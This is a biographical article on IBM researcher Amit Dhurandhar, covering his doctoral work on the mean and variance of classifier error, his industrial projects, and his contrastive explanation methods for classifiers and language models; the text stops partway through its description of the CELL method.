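# Amit Dhurandhar: from the theory of classifier error to explainable AI at IBM Research

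## Education, posts at IBM and main collaborators

Amit Dhurandhar is a machine learning researcher at IBM Research, which he joined after finishing his doctorate in 2009. He is known mostly for his work on explainable AI, which aims to show people why a model produced a particular output. He is the first author of the 2018 paper on the contrastive explanations method, which explains a model's decision partly by what is missing from the input. He also co-led the development of AI Explainability 360, IBM's open-source collection of explanation methods. Before that, he spent most of a decade on less visible problems, including the mathematics of classifier error, chip production and fraud in corporate purchasing.

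Several terms recur in Dhurandhar's work. A classifier is a trained model that assigns an input to one of several classes, such as a loan application to "approve" or "reject". A black-box model, usually a large neural network, is one whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose workings they cannot readily follow. An interpretable model is simple enough that people can directly follow how it reaches an output, as they can with a short decision tree. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output produced by a separate method after training. It can misdescribe the model because it comes from a separate method, and much of his later research deals with that problem.

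### Degrees and posts

The fullest dated account of Dhurandhar's career is a press release from Marquis Who's Who (2024), a biographical directory. According to the release, he earned a Bachelor of Engineering in computer engineering from Savitribai Phule Pune University in 2004, then a master's in computer science (2005) and a PhD in machine learning and data mining (2009) from the University of Florida. He joined IBM in 2009 as a postdoctoral researcher and became a research staff member in 2011. Since 2021 he has been a principal research scientist and "explainable AI strategic lead".

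Most of this fits with other records, though a press release that congratulates its own subject is not strong evidence. The University of Florida's *CISE Inaugural Alumni Awards Ceremony* confirms the doctorate but gives no year. *Amit Dhurandhar*, his page in the computer science bibliography dblp, starts with a 2005 conference paper on recognizing Devanagari script. Next come a 2009 journal article on analyzing classifier error, written with Alin Dobra, his doctoral adviser at Florida, and two 2010 papers on time series under his name alone. The same page places him at IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center in Yorktown Heights, New York. Only Marquis gives his job titles and their years.

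He was still at IBM Research in November 2026, according to his affiliation in *Spec-CoFrGeNet* (Pal, Dhurandhar and colleagues, 2026). The paper lists no job titles, so his 2024 title is the latest on record.

The November paper belongs to a line of work that began with explanation and has since moved some way from it. In 2021 Dhurandhar and five co-authors proposed CoFrNets, an interpretable neural network built from continued fractions, that is, fractions nested inside fractions. For an input $x$ and learned weights $w_0, w_1, w_2, \ldots$, each unit (a "ladder") computes

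$$w_0x + \cfrac{1}{w_1x + \cfrac{1}{w_2x + \cdots}}$$

Five years later, Dhurandhar, Chenthamarakshan and colleagues (2026), in *CoFrGeNet*, used the same ladders to make large language models (LLMs) smaller. LLMs are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to generate text. Nearly all current ones stack two kinds of component: attention, which mixes information between words, and feed-forward layers, which transform each word's representation separately. The team designed ladder-based replacements for both. Computers divide much more slowly than they multiply, and a ladder of depth $d$ needs $d$ divisions, so the team rewrote the ladder as a ratio of two polynomials, which needs only one division, and proved that training can reuse it. Their versions of two existing models, which originally had 1.5 billion and 3.2 billion parameters, used one half to two thirds as many parameters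 and performed competitively.

But a fraction can become extremely large when its denominator is near zero, so the earlier networks kept the denominator above a small cutoff. Soumyadeep Pal and colleagues found that training was very sensitive to the choice of cutoff, and that it was slower and less stable at 0.01. They replaced the cutoff with a rule that keeps each term of the ladder above a fixed size (1 at the two ends, 2 in between, plus a margin of 0.001), which guarantees that the denominator never reaches zero. Pal, of Michigan State University, led this paper, and Dhurandhar led the January one.

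### Chips, invoices and smells

In his early years at IBM, Dhurandhar worked largely on industrial data. dblp lists a 2013 paper with Sholom Weiss and Robert Baseman at KDD, a leading data mining conference, and a 2016 journal article by the same three and four others. Both are about predicting how a product will turn out while the factory is still making it, in this case microprocessors. Final testing shows how fast the chips on a silicon wafer run, but by then it is too late to do much about their speed. The team's models re-estimated a wafer's final speed after each manufacturing operation, so that engineers could correct wafers that were likely to turn out too slow or too fast.

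This was difficult because the factory took measurements sparsely, the population of wafers was unstable over time, and few measurements existed before the points at which a correction was still possible. In a manufacturing pilot, the models identified 125 wafers as fast in real time, and these proved significantly faster than average. Later corrective processing returned 25 nominally unacceptable wafers to normal operation. That count is modest, but it comes from an actual production line rather than historical data.

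Dhurandhar worked on procurement fraud for longer, from a 2011 paper on purchasing compliance to a 2019 patent. *Robust System for Identifying Procurement Fraud* (Dhurandhar, Ravi and colleagues, 2015) presented a tool that flags risky purchasing activity for human investigators and learns from their findings. To justify the tool, the paper cited a 2012 study by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, which estimated that the average company lost 5% of its revenue to unchecked fraud. Frauds took around 18 months to come to light, and audits caught only 3% of them.

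In its first six months of use, the IBM tool found over 80% more true positives (flagged cases that really were problems) than the tools the company's experts had used before. The figure doesn't cover false alarms, which also take up investigators' time. The same five authors described a related system for analyzing risky suppliers and other "procurement entities" at KDD that year. The method in the patent, *Ranking and tracking suspicious procurement entities* (Dhurandhar, 2019), starts from invoice data.

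Dhurandhar's work on smell was closer to basic science. *Accurate prediction of personalized olfactory perception from large-scale chemoinformatic features*, by other researchers, explains that the problem is difficult because some molecules with similar structures smell quite different, while some dissimilar ones smell almost the same. In *Predicting natural language descriptions of mono-molecular odorants*, Gutiérrez, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2018) approached the problem through the words people use to describe smells. They had two sets of human ratings of molecules, one on 19 general words such as "sweet" and "burnt", and the other on 146 more specific words such as "peach" and "lavender". The sets had 58 molecules in common.

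The researchers then used fastText, a program that represents each word as a list of 300 numbers based on the contexts in which people use it, so that words with similar uses get similar lists. It had lists for all 19 general words and 131 of the finer ones. From these lists the researchers learned a transformation from the general words to the finer ones, then applied it to the smell ratings. The idea is that if "peach" appears in similar contexts to "fruit" and "sweet" in ordinary text, a molecule's peach score should follow from its fruit and sweet scores.

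The word-based model had no ratings on the finer words to learn from, and its predicted scores correlated with the actual ones at a median of 0.47. To predict from the molecule itself, the team first used another model to estimate the 19 general scores from chemical features, and the correlation was 0.40. Combining the word-based model with one trained on real ratings worked better, with correlations above 0.5 for about half of the finer words. Their main result was predicting up to 70 words at that level, ten times as many as in earlier attempts.

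Guessing each word's average rating gives a correlation of around 0.6, higher than the word-based model's 0.47, but calculating those averages requires real ratings, which the model did not have. The method also relies on how words are used in text, where "sweet" is close to its opposite, "sour", whereas the human raters put "sweet" near "bakery" and "sour" near "decayed".

Dhurandhar is the second of five authors on that paper, which appeared in *Nature Communications*. The University of Florida also credits him with smell research published in *Science*.

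### Four collaborators

Kush Varshney, Karthikeyan Shanmugam, Ronny Luss and Pin-Yu Chen have often co-written papers with Dhurandhar. All four are among the twenty authors listed alphabetically on the main AI Explainability 360 articles. Shanmugam, Luss and Chen, but not Varshney, also co-wrote the 2018 contrastive explanations paper.

Varshney studied electrical engineering at MIT, completed his PhD there in 2010 and has worked at IBM since that year. His CV of May 2026 lists him as an IBM Fellow, the company's top technical rank, since April 2024 (Varshney, 2026). His interests in machine learning include AI governance, safety, fairness and interpretable models. He has worked with Dhurandhar since at least 2017, when they published an article on finding relevant information quickly during humanitarian crises. Their later joint papers cover explanation in healthcare, CoFrNets and the safety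 of interpretable models.

Luss's work with Dhurandhar has mostly been on explanation. The two wrote *When Stability Meets Sufficiency* (2024), and with others they extended contrastive explanations to text classifiers and then to LLMs. Patent Leaderboard's *Amit Dhurandhar* lists a September 2025 IBM patent on contrastive explanations for text, with Luss among the inventors.

Chen's joint papers with Dhurandhar cover a wider range of topics, including contrastive explanations, why neural networks fail on data unlike their training data (2023), and repurposing language models to fill in missing stretches of antibody sequences (2023).

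Shanmugam has co-written more than a dozen published papers with Dhurandhar. Many concern explanation or the improvement of simple models, but several from 2020 and 2021 are about training models that keep working when conditions change. The main example is *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, by Kartik Ahuja, Shanmugam, Varshney and Dhurandhar, in that order. ML Anthology's index of machine learning papers, *Dhurandhar, Amit*, lists it under the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning.

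If most of the cows in the training photographs stand on grass, a classifier may learn to rely on the grass and then fail on a cow at the beach. Invariant risk minimization, which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses training data from several environments, such as different farms or cameras, and looks for a rule that is the best available in every one of them. This should exclude cues like grass, whose link to cows varies from place to place. The original formulation is hard to solve because it nests one optimization problem inside another.

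Ahuja and his co-authors turned the search into a game. Each environment is a player with its own classifier, and the overall prediction is the average of all the classifiers. The players take turns adjusting their own classifiers to reduce the average's error on their own data, while the others stay fixed. Play stops when no player can do better by changing alone, a state called a Nash equilibrium. The researchers proved that the equilibria of this game correspond to the rules that the original method was looking for. In their experiments, the game matched or beat the original method's accuracy and varied much less from run to run. Follow-up papers in 2021 examined when such training converges and when it is preferable to ordinary training. In April 2025, the same four researchers received an IBM patent, *Learning robust predictors using game theory*, which Patent Leaderboard also lists.

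### Awards

Marquis lists two "Best of ICDM" distinctions for Dhurandhar from the IEEE International Conference on Data Mining, for 2015 and 2020. dblp lists one paper of his at that conference in each of those years: one with Tsuyoshi Idé on making predictions from questionnaire answers, and one with Karthik Gurumoorthy on learning when only some of the positive examples are labeled. IBM gave him Outstanding Technical Achievement Awards in 2019 and 2023 and a Corporate Technical Recognition Award in 2021. Varshney lists an Outstanding Technical Achievement Award for 2019 and a corporate technical award for 2021, both for "Trustworthy AI", so Dhurandhar probably received his awards from those two years as part of a team.

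In spring 2025 the University of Florida's computer science department held its first alumni awards ceremony and gave Amit Dhurandhar the Distinguished Alumni Award for Career Achievement. The citation mentions applications in healthcare, retail and semiconductor manufacturing, an award for deployed applications from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and his part in AI Explainability 360. The university describes his research as "understanding AI through its statistical and output behaviors". This is fairly accurate, because explanation methods for black-box models mostly work by changing an input and observing how the output changes. The statistical side goes back to his doctorate, when he and Dobra studied how a classifier's error behaves.

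## Doctoral research on how classifier error behaves

A learning algorithm is a procedure that turns data into a classifier. The usual test is to train it on some data and count how often the resulting classifier is wrong on new cases. The count depends partly on luck, since a different sample from the same source would have produced a different classifier. Dhurandhar and his adviser, Alin Dobra, wanted to know how an algorithm performs across all the training sets of a given size that it could receive, rather than how any one classifier performs.

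Outside the dissertation, the best record of this work is a group of papers by Dhurandhar and Dobra. They presented the general method in a 2009 article in *ACM Transactions on Knowledge Discovery from Data*. They had already applied it to decision trees in *Probabilistic Characterization of Random Decision Trees*, published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in October 2008. A short 2009 workshop paper, *Evaluating Evaluation Measures*, gives their results on cross-validation.

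### Generalization error and how people estimate it

The central quantity is generalization error (GE), the probability that a trained classifier is wrong on a new input from the same source as its training data. Averaging GE over all possible training sets shows how well the algorithm does on average. The variance of GE shows how much the outcome depends on the particular training set, which matters because most users have only one data set.

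Users can't calculate GE directly, because they don't know the distribution their data came from. They estimate it instead with model selection measures, which they then use to choose between models:

- **Hold-out error:** set aside part of the data, train on the rest, and record the fraction of the set-aside cases that the classifier gets wrong.
- **Cross-validation error:** split the data into $k$ equal parts, or folds, calculate the hold-out error $k$ times with a different fold set aside each time, and average the results.
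- **Leave-one-out error:** do the same with as many folds as there are data points, so that each test set is a single point.

These estimates also vary from sample to sample, so each has its own mean and variance. Dhurandhar and Dobra complained that practitioners had only rules of thumb for deciding how much data to set aside and how many folds to use, while much of the theory described what happens as the sample grows without limit.

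Statistical learning theory offered bounds on error that hold for finite samples from any distribution, but they have to be loose to cover every case. Bengio and Grandvalet had also proved that no estimator of the variance of cross-validation is unbiased for all distributions, and that simple estimators may greatly underestimate it.

### The semi-analytical method

Dhurandhar and Dobra avoided the obstacle by assuming that the distribution is known. The researcher first chooses a distribution, which gives a probability for every combination of input and class, and then derives formulas for the mean and variance of the algorithm's error. The researcher then plots the formulas while varying the sample size, the number of folds or the strength of the link between inputs and classes.

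They called the method "semi-analytical" because the formulas alone may be too complicated to interpret. In *Evaluating Evaluation Measures* they argued that theorists who insist on neat formulas get weak results, while experimenters need a huge number of runs to get precise ones. They compromised by accepting ugly formulas that a computer could evaluate quickly, and learning from the plots.

The formula for the mean is

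$$E[GE] = \sum_x P(x) \sum_y P(\zeta(x)=y)\,P(Y(x)\neq y)$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ is a class, $\zeta$ is the trained classifier and $Y(x)$ is the true class of $x$. For each input, the formula multiplies the probability that the classifier predicts $y$ by the probability that $y$ is wrong, and sums these products over the classes. It then averages the sums over all inputs, weighted by their probability. Only $P(\zeta(x)=y)$ depends on the algorithm. It is the probability that a randomly drawn training set would lead the algorithm to predict $y$ at $x$.

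The mean needs only one input at a time because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, even when the parts depend on each other. The variance needs the average of the squared error, and squaring a sum multiplies every term by every other term:

$$E[GE^2] = \sum_{x,x'} P(x)P(x') \sum_{y,y'} P(\zeta(x)=y,\ \zeta(x')=y')\,P(Y(x)\neq y)\,P(Y(x')\neq y')$$

Subtracting $E[GE]^2$ gives the variance. The formula needs pairs of inputs because one training set determines the classifier's predictions at both $x$ and $x'$, so an unrepresentative sample can make both wrong. The computation therefore grows in proportion to the number of possible inputs for the mean, and to the square of that number for the variance. Going through every possible training set would be impractical, because even with only three yes-or-no attributes and 100 training points, there are around $10^{14}$ of them by the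 formula in the 2008 paper.

An invented example shows the method at its smallest. Suppose there is only one possible input, which belongs to class 1 with probability 0.7 and to class 2 otherwise. The algorithm sees three training points and predicts whichever class is more common among them. It predicts class 1 if at least two of the three points belong to class 1, which has probability

$$0.7^3 + 3(0.7^2)(0.3) = 0.784$$

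A classifier that predicts class 1 is wrong 30% of the time, and one that predicts class 2 is wrong 70% of the time. The mean error is therefore

$$0.784 \times 0.3 + 0.216 \times 0.7 = 0.3864$$

and the variance is

$$0.784 \times 0.3^2 + 0.216 \times 0.7^2 - 0.3864^2 \approx 0.027$$

which is a standard deviation of about 0.165. With five training points the mean error falls to 0.365. A result about unlimited data would give only the eventual value, 0.3, and not how far a small sample falls short of it.

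Dhurandhar and Dobra would have preferred to calculate the full distribution of GE, but this is usually impractical because it means listing every combination of random choices that leads to each value. They argued that the mean and variance still give useful guarantees. In the example, Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can fall far from its mean, puts the chance of ending up with the bad classifier at no more than 28% (the true chance is 21.6%).

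### How many folds?

The same approach works for the model selection measures. On average, the hold-out error equals the mean GE of classifiers trained on the data that remain after the split. Cross-validation has the same property, so with few folds it tends to overstate the error of a classifier trained on all the data. Its variance is more complicated. If $HE_i$ is the hold-out error in run $i$, then

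$$\mathrm{Var}(CE) = \frac{1}{k}\mathrm{Var}(HE_i) + \frac{k-1}{k}\mathrm{Cov}(HE_i, HE_j)$$

where the covariance measures how far the errors in two different runs rise and fall together. If the runs were independent, the covariance would be zero and averaging more of them would steadily reduce the variance. But they aren't independent, because they reuse the same data.

In an extreme case, the algorithm from the example has just two data points and uses two folds. One run trains on the first point and tests on the second, and the other does the reverse. Both runs are right if the points belong to the same class and wrong if they don't, so the second run adds no information and averaging the two doesn't reduce the variance.

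The training sets overlap more as the number of folds increases. With two folds, they have no data in common, but with ten, any two of them share eight ninths of their data.

Dhurandhar and Dobra studied this trade-off for naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats each attribute of an input as separate evidence about its class. When the sample was small and the attributes were only weakly related to the class, they found a V-shaped curve, with cross-validation performing best at around 10 to 20 folds and worse with fewer or more. They explained the shape by the covariances between runs and gave the details in a separate manuscript they had submitted for publication.

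The result gives some support to the common practice of using ten folds, but only under those conditions. The effect was also small. The plot runs only from 0.48 to 0.52, and guessing between two equally common classes gives an error of 0.5. The plot shows the mean of the cross-validation error plus its standard deviation, so a low value means that the estimate is low and steady, which isn't quite the same as being close to the true error.

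They also plotted how hold-out and cross-validation error approach the true error as the data set grows, up to 5,000 points. Based on these plots, they suggested using cross-validation for smaller samples and hold-out, which takes less computation, for larger ones. The sample size at which to switch would have to be calculated from the formulas for each algorithm and distribution.

Researchers are still working on how to choose the number of folds. Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger (2025), in *The Structure of Cross-Validation Error*, also started from the idea that the best number may depend on the combination of algorithm and distribution. In *Minimax Limits of k-Fold Cross-Validation via Majority* (2026), they described principled guidance on the number of folds as "largely absent", mainly because the errors in different folds depend on each other. To get exact results, they analyzed an algorithm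 that predicts the majority class, much like the one in the example. How much data to hold out is also an open question. According to *Optimal Hold-Out Size in Cross-Validation* (2025), existing large-sample theory gives no usable rule for a particular finite data set.

### Random decision trees

A decision tree checks one attribute of an input after another until the input reaches a leaf, where the tree predicts the most common class among the training points in that leaf. Most tree-building algorithms choose the attributes that best separate the classes. A random decision tree uses randomly chosen attributes, but collections of such trees often do better than more carefully built ones.

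In the 2008 paper, Dhurandhar and Dobra derived formulas for random trees with three rules for when to stop growing. Fixed-height trees stop after checking a set number of attributes. Purity trees stop when all the training points in a branch belong to one class, and scarcity trees stop when a branch has too few points.

If the tree's height is fixed at three and there are five attributes, the tree could check any of ten sets of attributes for a given input, each with probability one tenth. For each set, the formula uses the probability that a given class is the most common among training points that match the input on those three attributes. Averaging the ten probabilities gives $P(\zeta(x)=y)$ without building any trees.

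The variance is harder to calculate. Two inputs passing through the same tree must start at the same attribute, and they can separate only at an attribute on which they differ. The formula therefore has to count all the ways two paths can exist in one tree.

The obvious alternative is Monte Carlo simulation, drawing many random training sets, building a tree from each and measuring the errors. The researchers compared the mean error plus its standard deviation under the two approaches, using artificial data with two equally common classes. They used five attributes with two or three values each, or eight attributes with two values each, and varied how strongly the attributes were related to the class.

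With 100 training points, they could evaluate the formulas exactly. Simulation with the same amount of computing gave reasonable but less accurate answers. With 10,000 points, exact evaluation was too slow, because the computation required grows with the square of the sample size for fixed-height trees and with the cube for the others. They therefore used simulation to estimate the individual probabilities in the formulas. For fixed-height and scarcity trees, this was significantly more accurate than simulating whole trees, even with ten times as many iterations for the whole trees. They measured accuracy against a simulation with about 200 times as many iterations, so the comparison didn't depend on the formulas being right.

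Simulation did much better on purity trees, especially when the attributes were only weakly related to the class. In that case, a sample of 10,000 points was likely to contain every combination of attribute values and class, so the branches rarely became pure and the trees used every attribute. Such trees have the same leaves whatever order they check the attributes in, so the random choice of attributes made no difference and simulation had much less variation to cover.

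The other comparison was with a bound that Leo Breiman published in 2001 for random forests, which are collections of trees that vote on each prediction. His upper bound on the error is

$$\frac{\kappa(1-s^2)}{s^2}$$

where $\kappa$ is the correlation between the trees and $s$ measures how strong the classifier is. An error rate can't exceed 1, so a bound above 1 is useless. On the artificial data, 85 of the 90 values that the researchers calculated were above 1, and some were in the millions. On three real data sets the bounds ranged from 1.91 to 180.93.

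This comparison strongly favored their method because Breiman's bound relies on having many mostly uncorrelated trees, and a single tree has $\kappa = 1$. Dhurandhar and Dobra acknowledged this and left forests for later. After moving to IBM, Dhurandhar returned to forests alone in *Bounds on the moments for an ensemble of random decision trees* (Dhurandhar, 2015), where he found bounds for collections of trees that tended to be significantly tighter than Breiman's. He and Dobra had derived exact values only for single trees.

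### The price of precision

The main drawback, according to the workshop paper, is that each algorithm needs its own formulas, which "can be tedious to obtain". By 2009 the pair had derived formulas for naive Bayes, decision trees and the nearest-neighbor method, which classifies an input by looking at the most similar training points. Even with the formulas, the calculation can become too large. Without a suitable stopping rule, the number of possible paths through a tree can grow exponentially with the number of attributes, which limits the analysis to small or medium-sized trees. The researchers recommended combining stopping rules to reduce the number of paths.

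The assumption of a known distribution is a more basic problem, because people use machine learning when they don't know the distribution. Dhurandhar and Dobra addressed this by building a distribution from real data. They split each continuous attribute at its mean, counted how often each combination of attributes and class occurred, and treated the proportions as the true probabilities. They did this for three public data sets, on balloons, space shuttle landings and diabetes among Pima Indians, and again found the formulas more accurate than simulation. They argued that the results would hold for other data sets with a similar structure or source.

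That works well when there are plenty of data for each combination. But eight yes-or-no attributes and two classes already make 512 combinations, and the three data sets had only tens or hundreds of rows. Any combination missing from the data gets a probability of zero, as if it were impossible. The formulas are then exact for the constructed distribution, but the results may be wrong for the real one. The tests on real data showed that the formulas beat simulation when both used the same constructed distribution. They didn't measure how well that distribution matched the real one.

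Dhurandhar and Dobra hoped that algorithm designers would use the method. Designers typically tested a new algorithm on 5 to 20 data sets, and when it did badly on some, they often couldn't tell why. With formulas, designers could vary one condition at a time and find out where the algorithm failed.

Some evidence suggests that not all researchers in the area knew of this work. A later study of Bayesian networks, *What is an optimal value of k in k-fold cross-validation*, tested seven numbers of folds on samples of 50, 500 and 5,000. According to its summary, "few if any studies" had examined how the number of folds affects results on data with known statistical properties. Dhurandhar and Dobra had done this about a decade earlier for naive Bayes, the simplest kind of Bayesian network.

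## Experiments on contrastive explanations

In his doctoral work, Dhurandhar studied how a learning algorithm behaves on average over many possible data sets. His best-known work, the contrastive explanations method (CEM), explains a single decision by a single model. *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) presented the method at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Dhurandhar and Pin-Yu Chen contributed equally to the paper. Their co-authors were Luss, Shanmugam and Payel Das at IBM, and Chun-Chen Tu and Paishun Ting at the University of Michigan.

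The main example comes from medicine. A patient has a cough, a cold and a fever, but no chills or sputum (mucus from the lungs). The symptoms could mean flu or pneumonia, and the doctor diagnoses flu because the chills and sputum are missing. An explanation that listed only the symptoms would leave out the reason the doctor chose flu over pneumonia.

CEM looks for both parts of such an explanation. A pertinent positive is a minimal set of features present in the input that is enough for the model to give the same class. A pertinent negative is a minimal set of features absent from the input whose addition would change the class, so their absence supports the prediction. Earlier methods could already highlight features that counted against a prediction, but those features were present in the input.

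Here is an invented example. A model scores patients by

$$\text{score} = \text{cough} + \text{fever} - 3 \times \text{chills} - 1.5 \times \text{sputum}$$

where each symptom counts as 1 if the patient has it and 0 if not. The model predicts flu if the score is above zero and pneumonia otherwise. A patient with only a cough and a fever scores 2, so the prediction is flu.

A cough alone would score 1, which is still flu, so the cough is a pertinent positive. The same is true of the fever, so the pertinent positive isn't unique, and someone who saw only one of the two could wrongly conclude that the other didn't matter. Adding chills would lower the score to −1 and change the prediction to pneumonia, while adding sputum alone would leave the score at 0.5. Chills are therefore the smallest pertinent negative.

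A pertinent positive is enough for a classification only in a narrow sense, because CEM tests it with every other feature switched off. A cough, for example, is enough for a diagnosis of flu only if the patient has no chills.

### The two optimization problems

With four symptoms, it is easy to try every combination. An image has hundreds of pixels or more, so the team turned each definition into an optimization problem. Let $x_0$ be the input, $t_0$ the class the model gives it, and $[\mathrm{Pred}(x)]_i$ the model's score for class $i$ on an input $x$. To find a pertinent negative, the method looks for the addition $\delta$ that solves

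$$\min_{\delta \in \mathcal{X}/x_0} \; c \cdot f^{\text{neg}}_\kappa(x_0,\delta) + \beta\|\delta\|_1 + \|\delta\|_2^2 + \gamma\,\|x_0+\delta-\mathrm{AE}(x_0+\delta)\|_2^2$$

where

$$f^{\text{neg}}_\kappa(x_0,\delta) = \max\Big\{[\mathrm{Pred}(x_0+\delta)]_{t_0} - \max_{i\neq t_0}[\mathrm{Pred}(x_0+\delta)]_i,\; -\kappa\Big\}$$

Minimizing the loss $f^{\text{neg}}_\kappa$ pushes the input into another class. The loss equals the original class's score minus the highest score among the other classes, and it stops falling once another class's score is higher than the original's by a chosen margin $\kappa$. The weight $c$ controls how much the loss counts relative to the penalties that follow.

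Two of the penalties keep the change small. The first, $\|\delta\|_1$, adds up the sizes of the changes to the features. It pushes most of these changes to exactly zero, so the explanation involves few features. The second, $\|\delta\|_2^2$, adds up the squares of the changes, which discourages a large change to any one feature. The weight $\beta$ sets the balance between the two.

The last penalty keeps the result realistic. $\mathrm{AE}$ is an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress typical inputs and rebuild them. It rebuilds a normal handwritten digit well and scattered dots badly, so a large difference between an input and its rebuilt version suggests the input is unrealistic. If there is no good autoencoder, $\gamma$ is zero and the term disappears.

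The set $\mathcal{X}/x_0$ contains only additions. Without that restriction, the problem would be close to constructing an adversarial example, an input changed slightly to fool a model. The researchers acknowledged that they had adapted methods used for such attacks.

For a pertinent positive, $\delta$ is the part of the input that the method keeps:

$$\min_{\delta \in \mathcal{X}\cap x_0} \; c \cdot f^{\text{pos}}_\kappa(x_0,\delta) + \beta\|\delta\|_1 + \|\delta\|_2^2 + \gamma\,\|\delta-\mathrm{AE}(\delta)\|_2^2$$

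$$f^{\text{pos}}_\kappa(x_0,\delta) = \max\Big\{\max_{i\neq t_0}[\mathrm{Pred}(\delta)]_i - [\mathrm{Pred}(\delta)]_{t_0},\; -\kappa\Big\}$$

The loss now rewards the original class for staying ahead, and the penalties strip away as much of the input as possible.

The team solved both problems with the FISTA algorithm. Each step moves $\delta$ slightly in the direction that reduces the loss and the smooth penalties. It then shrinks every entry toward zero, setting the smallest ones to exactly zero, and cancels any change that violates the restriction. Momentum from earlier steps speeds up the search. They ran 1,000 steps for each of nine values of $c$, starting at 0.1 and multiplying $c$ by ten whenever a run found no valid answer, and kept the smallest change that worked.

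### Digits, invoices and brain scans

The first experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and a neural network that classified 99.4% of the test images correctly. For one image of a 3, the pertinent negative was a short horizontal line at the top, which would have made the network classify the image as a 5. Other additions made it classify a 4 and a 7 as 9s. With the autoencoder, the highlighted shapes were thicker and easier to recognize.

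The researchers compared the results by eye with those of two established methods, neither of which identifies features whose absence matters to the prediction. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's behavior around one input, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) traces a prediction back through the network to individual pixels.

The second experiment used a year of invoices from a large corporation, and here experts judged the explanations. The millions of invoices came from vendors in 150 countries, and the approval team had labeled them as low, medium or high risk. A neural network predicted the labels with 91.6% accuracy in cross-validation.

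Experts then reviewed the explanations for 45 invoices, 15 at each risk level. They accepted 90.3% of CEM's pertinent positives, compared with 88.2% of the nearest equivalents from LRP and 86.6% of those from LIME. The lead over LRP is about one invoice in 45, which is too small to show that CEM was better at this part of the task.

The experts also accepted 94.7% of the pertinent negatives, for which the other methods had no equivalent. One medium-risk invoice involved a risky type of purchase and a vendor in a high-risk country, but the vendor was registered with the company. The pertinent negative was the vendor's presence on a list of forbidden parties, which the expert agreed would certainly have blocked the invoice.

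The third experiment used brain scans of 147 autistic and 146 neurotypical people. CEM's pertinent positives most often involved the brain's visual network in four of the five people whom the model classified as autistic, compared with two of the five for LRP. The researchers counted this in CEM's favor because it agreed with earlier findings on autism. But they examined explanations for only ten people, and the classifier was right just 61% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing, so explanations of its decisions reveal little about autism.

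In all three experiments, every pertinent positive kept the original class and every pertinent negative changed it. This result is only limited evidence for the method, because the search selects its answers using these same criteria.

The 2022 survey *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision* calls CEM the first contrastive method. IBM included CEM in AI Explainability 360 in 2019.

### Extending the method to other models and data

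CEM needed a model's gradients, which measure how its scores respond to a tiny change in each feature. Random forests have no usable gradients, and a company may let outsiders submit inputs to its model without giving them access to its gradients. In *Model Agnostic Contrastive Explanations for Structured Data*, Dhurandhar, Pedapati and colleagues (2019) introduced MACEM, a version of CEM that estimates the gradients by making small random changes to the input and recording how the class probabilities change.

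MACEM also dropped the assumption that zero means "absent", which holds for black pixels but not for a loan applicant's age. Instead, it gives each feature a base value, which is the median for numbers and the most common value for categories unless the user supplies a better one. Adding something now means moving away from the base value. Categories have no natural order, so MACEM arranges them by rarity. If three values occur 11, 6 and 1 times, it places them at 0, 0.5 and 1.

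The team compared MACEM with LIME on five data sets. A finance expert judged both methods' explanations for 50 cases from a decision tree, without knowing which method had produced which. The expert found 41 of MACEM's pertinent positives reasonable, compared with about 34 of LIME's, and 39 of MACEM's pertinent negatives, compared with 15 of LIME's. An expert on smell gave similar verdicts on explanations of a model that predicted whether molecules smell pleasant. LIME wasn't designed to find pertinent negatives, and the researchers had to construct them from its output, so the pertinent positives are the fairer comparison. The journal version, *Model Agnostic Contrastive Explanations for Classification Models*, appeared in 2024.

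Color images presented a different problem because brightening a pixel doesn't necessarily add anything to them, and the background can be any color. *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions* (Luss, Chen and colleagues, 2019) defined addition through concepts that people recognize, such as makeup or high cheekbones. Separate classifiers measure how strongly each concept is present, and the search tries to increase a few of them without reducing any. A generative network keeps the picture realistic. Dhurandhar was one of five equal contributors.

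In tests on celebrity photographs, the method explained one "not smiling" prediction by the absence of high cheekbones. On skin lesions, it showed that the model would have classified one melanoma as a harmless mole if the lesion had been rounder.

The explanations depend on the concept classifiers, some of which were inaccurate. The classifier for "oval face" was right only 63.7% of the time, yet that concept appears in two of the paper's five main examples with faces. Another pertinent negative removed a woman's bangs, although the method is supposed only to add features. This could happen because the rule against removal is a penalty that other terms in the objective can outweigh.

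Two hundred online workers with jobs in information technology rated the explanations for the face images. They found the contrastive explanations slightly more useful than those from LIME or Grad-CAM, which produces heat maps. The advantage came mainly from the pertinent negatives, while the pertinent positives scored about the same as Grad-CAM. The study did not test whether the explanations helped people predict what the model would do.

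*Let the CAT out of the bag* (Chemmengath, Azad, Luss and Dhurandhar, 2021), a later study of text classifiers, did test prediction. A sentence can't change by a tiny amount, as a pixel can, and readers notice awkward wording, so the paper's method, CAT, edits whole words. It finds the words that matter most to the classifier, then deletes them, replaces them or inserts others beside them. A language model called BERT suggests the new words, and CAT keeps the edited texts that best combine a changed class with few edits and natural wording. CAT also reports which topics the edit added or removed, using 42 topics from two other news and discussion data sets.

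In one example, CAT changed "Movie Studios to sue illegal film file traders" to "film tax traders", which changed the headline's class from science and technology to business. CAT changed the class of every text in the tests, while GYC, a rival method, did so for 42% to 72% of them, depending on the data set. On news headlines, CAT edited about a fifth of the words, while GYC and another rival, MICE, edited around two fifths.

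Seventy-five people with backgrounds in data science, engineering or business analytics then tried to work out the model's prediction from the explanations alone. They were more accurate with CAT than with either competing method.

The topic labels deserve more caution. When CAT replaced "chrome" with "rust" in a sentence about a sink, it listed "space" as an added topic, and the researchers pointed out that rust is a concern in space exploration. But the label comes from a separate topic classifier, so it may reflect how that classifier processes the word rather than how the model under study does.

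### Contrastive explanations for language models

LLMs removed the last fixed point, because an LLM that writes a paragraph doesn't choose between classes, so there is no class to change. *CELL your Model* (2024), another paper by Luss and Dhurandhar with a colleague, replaced the class with a score for any property of the response that matters to the user. The method needs only to send prompts and read the responses. It works as follows:

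1. The user chooses a property, such as how preferable a response is or whether it contradicts the original one, and a scoring function that measures it.
2. CELL records the LLM's response to the original prompt.
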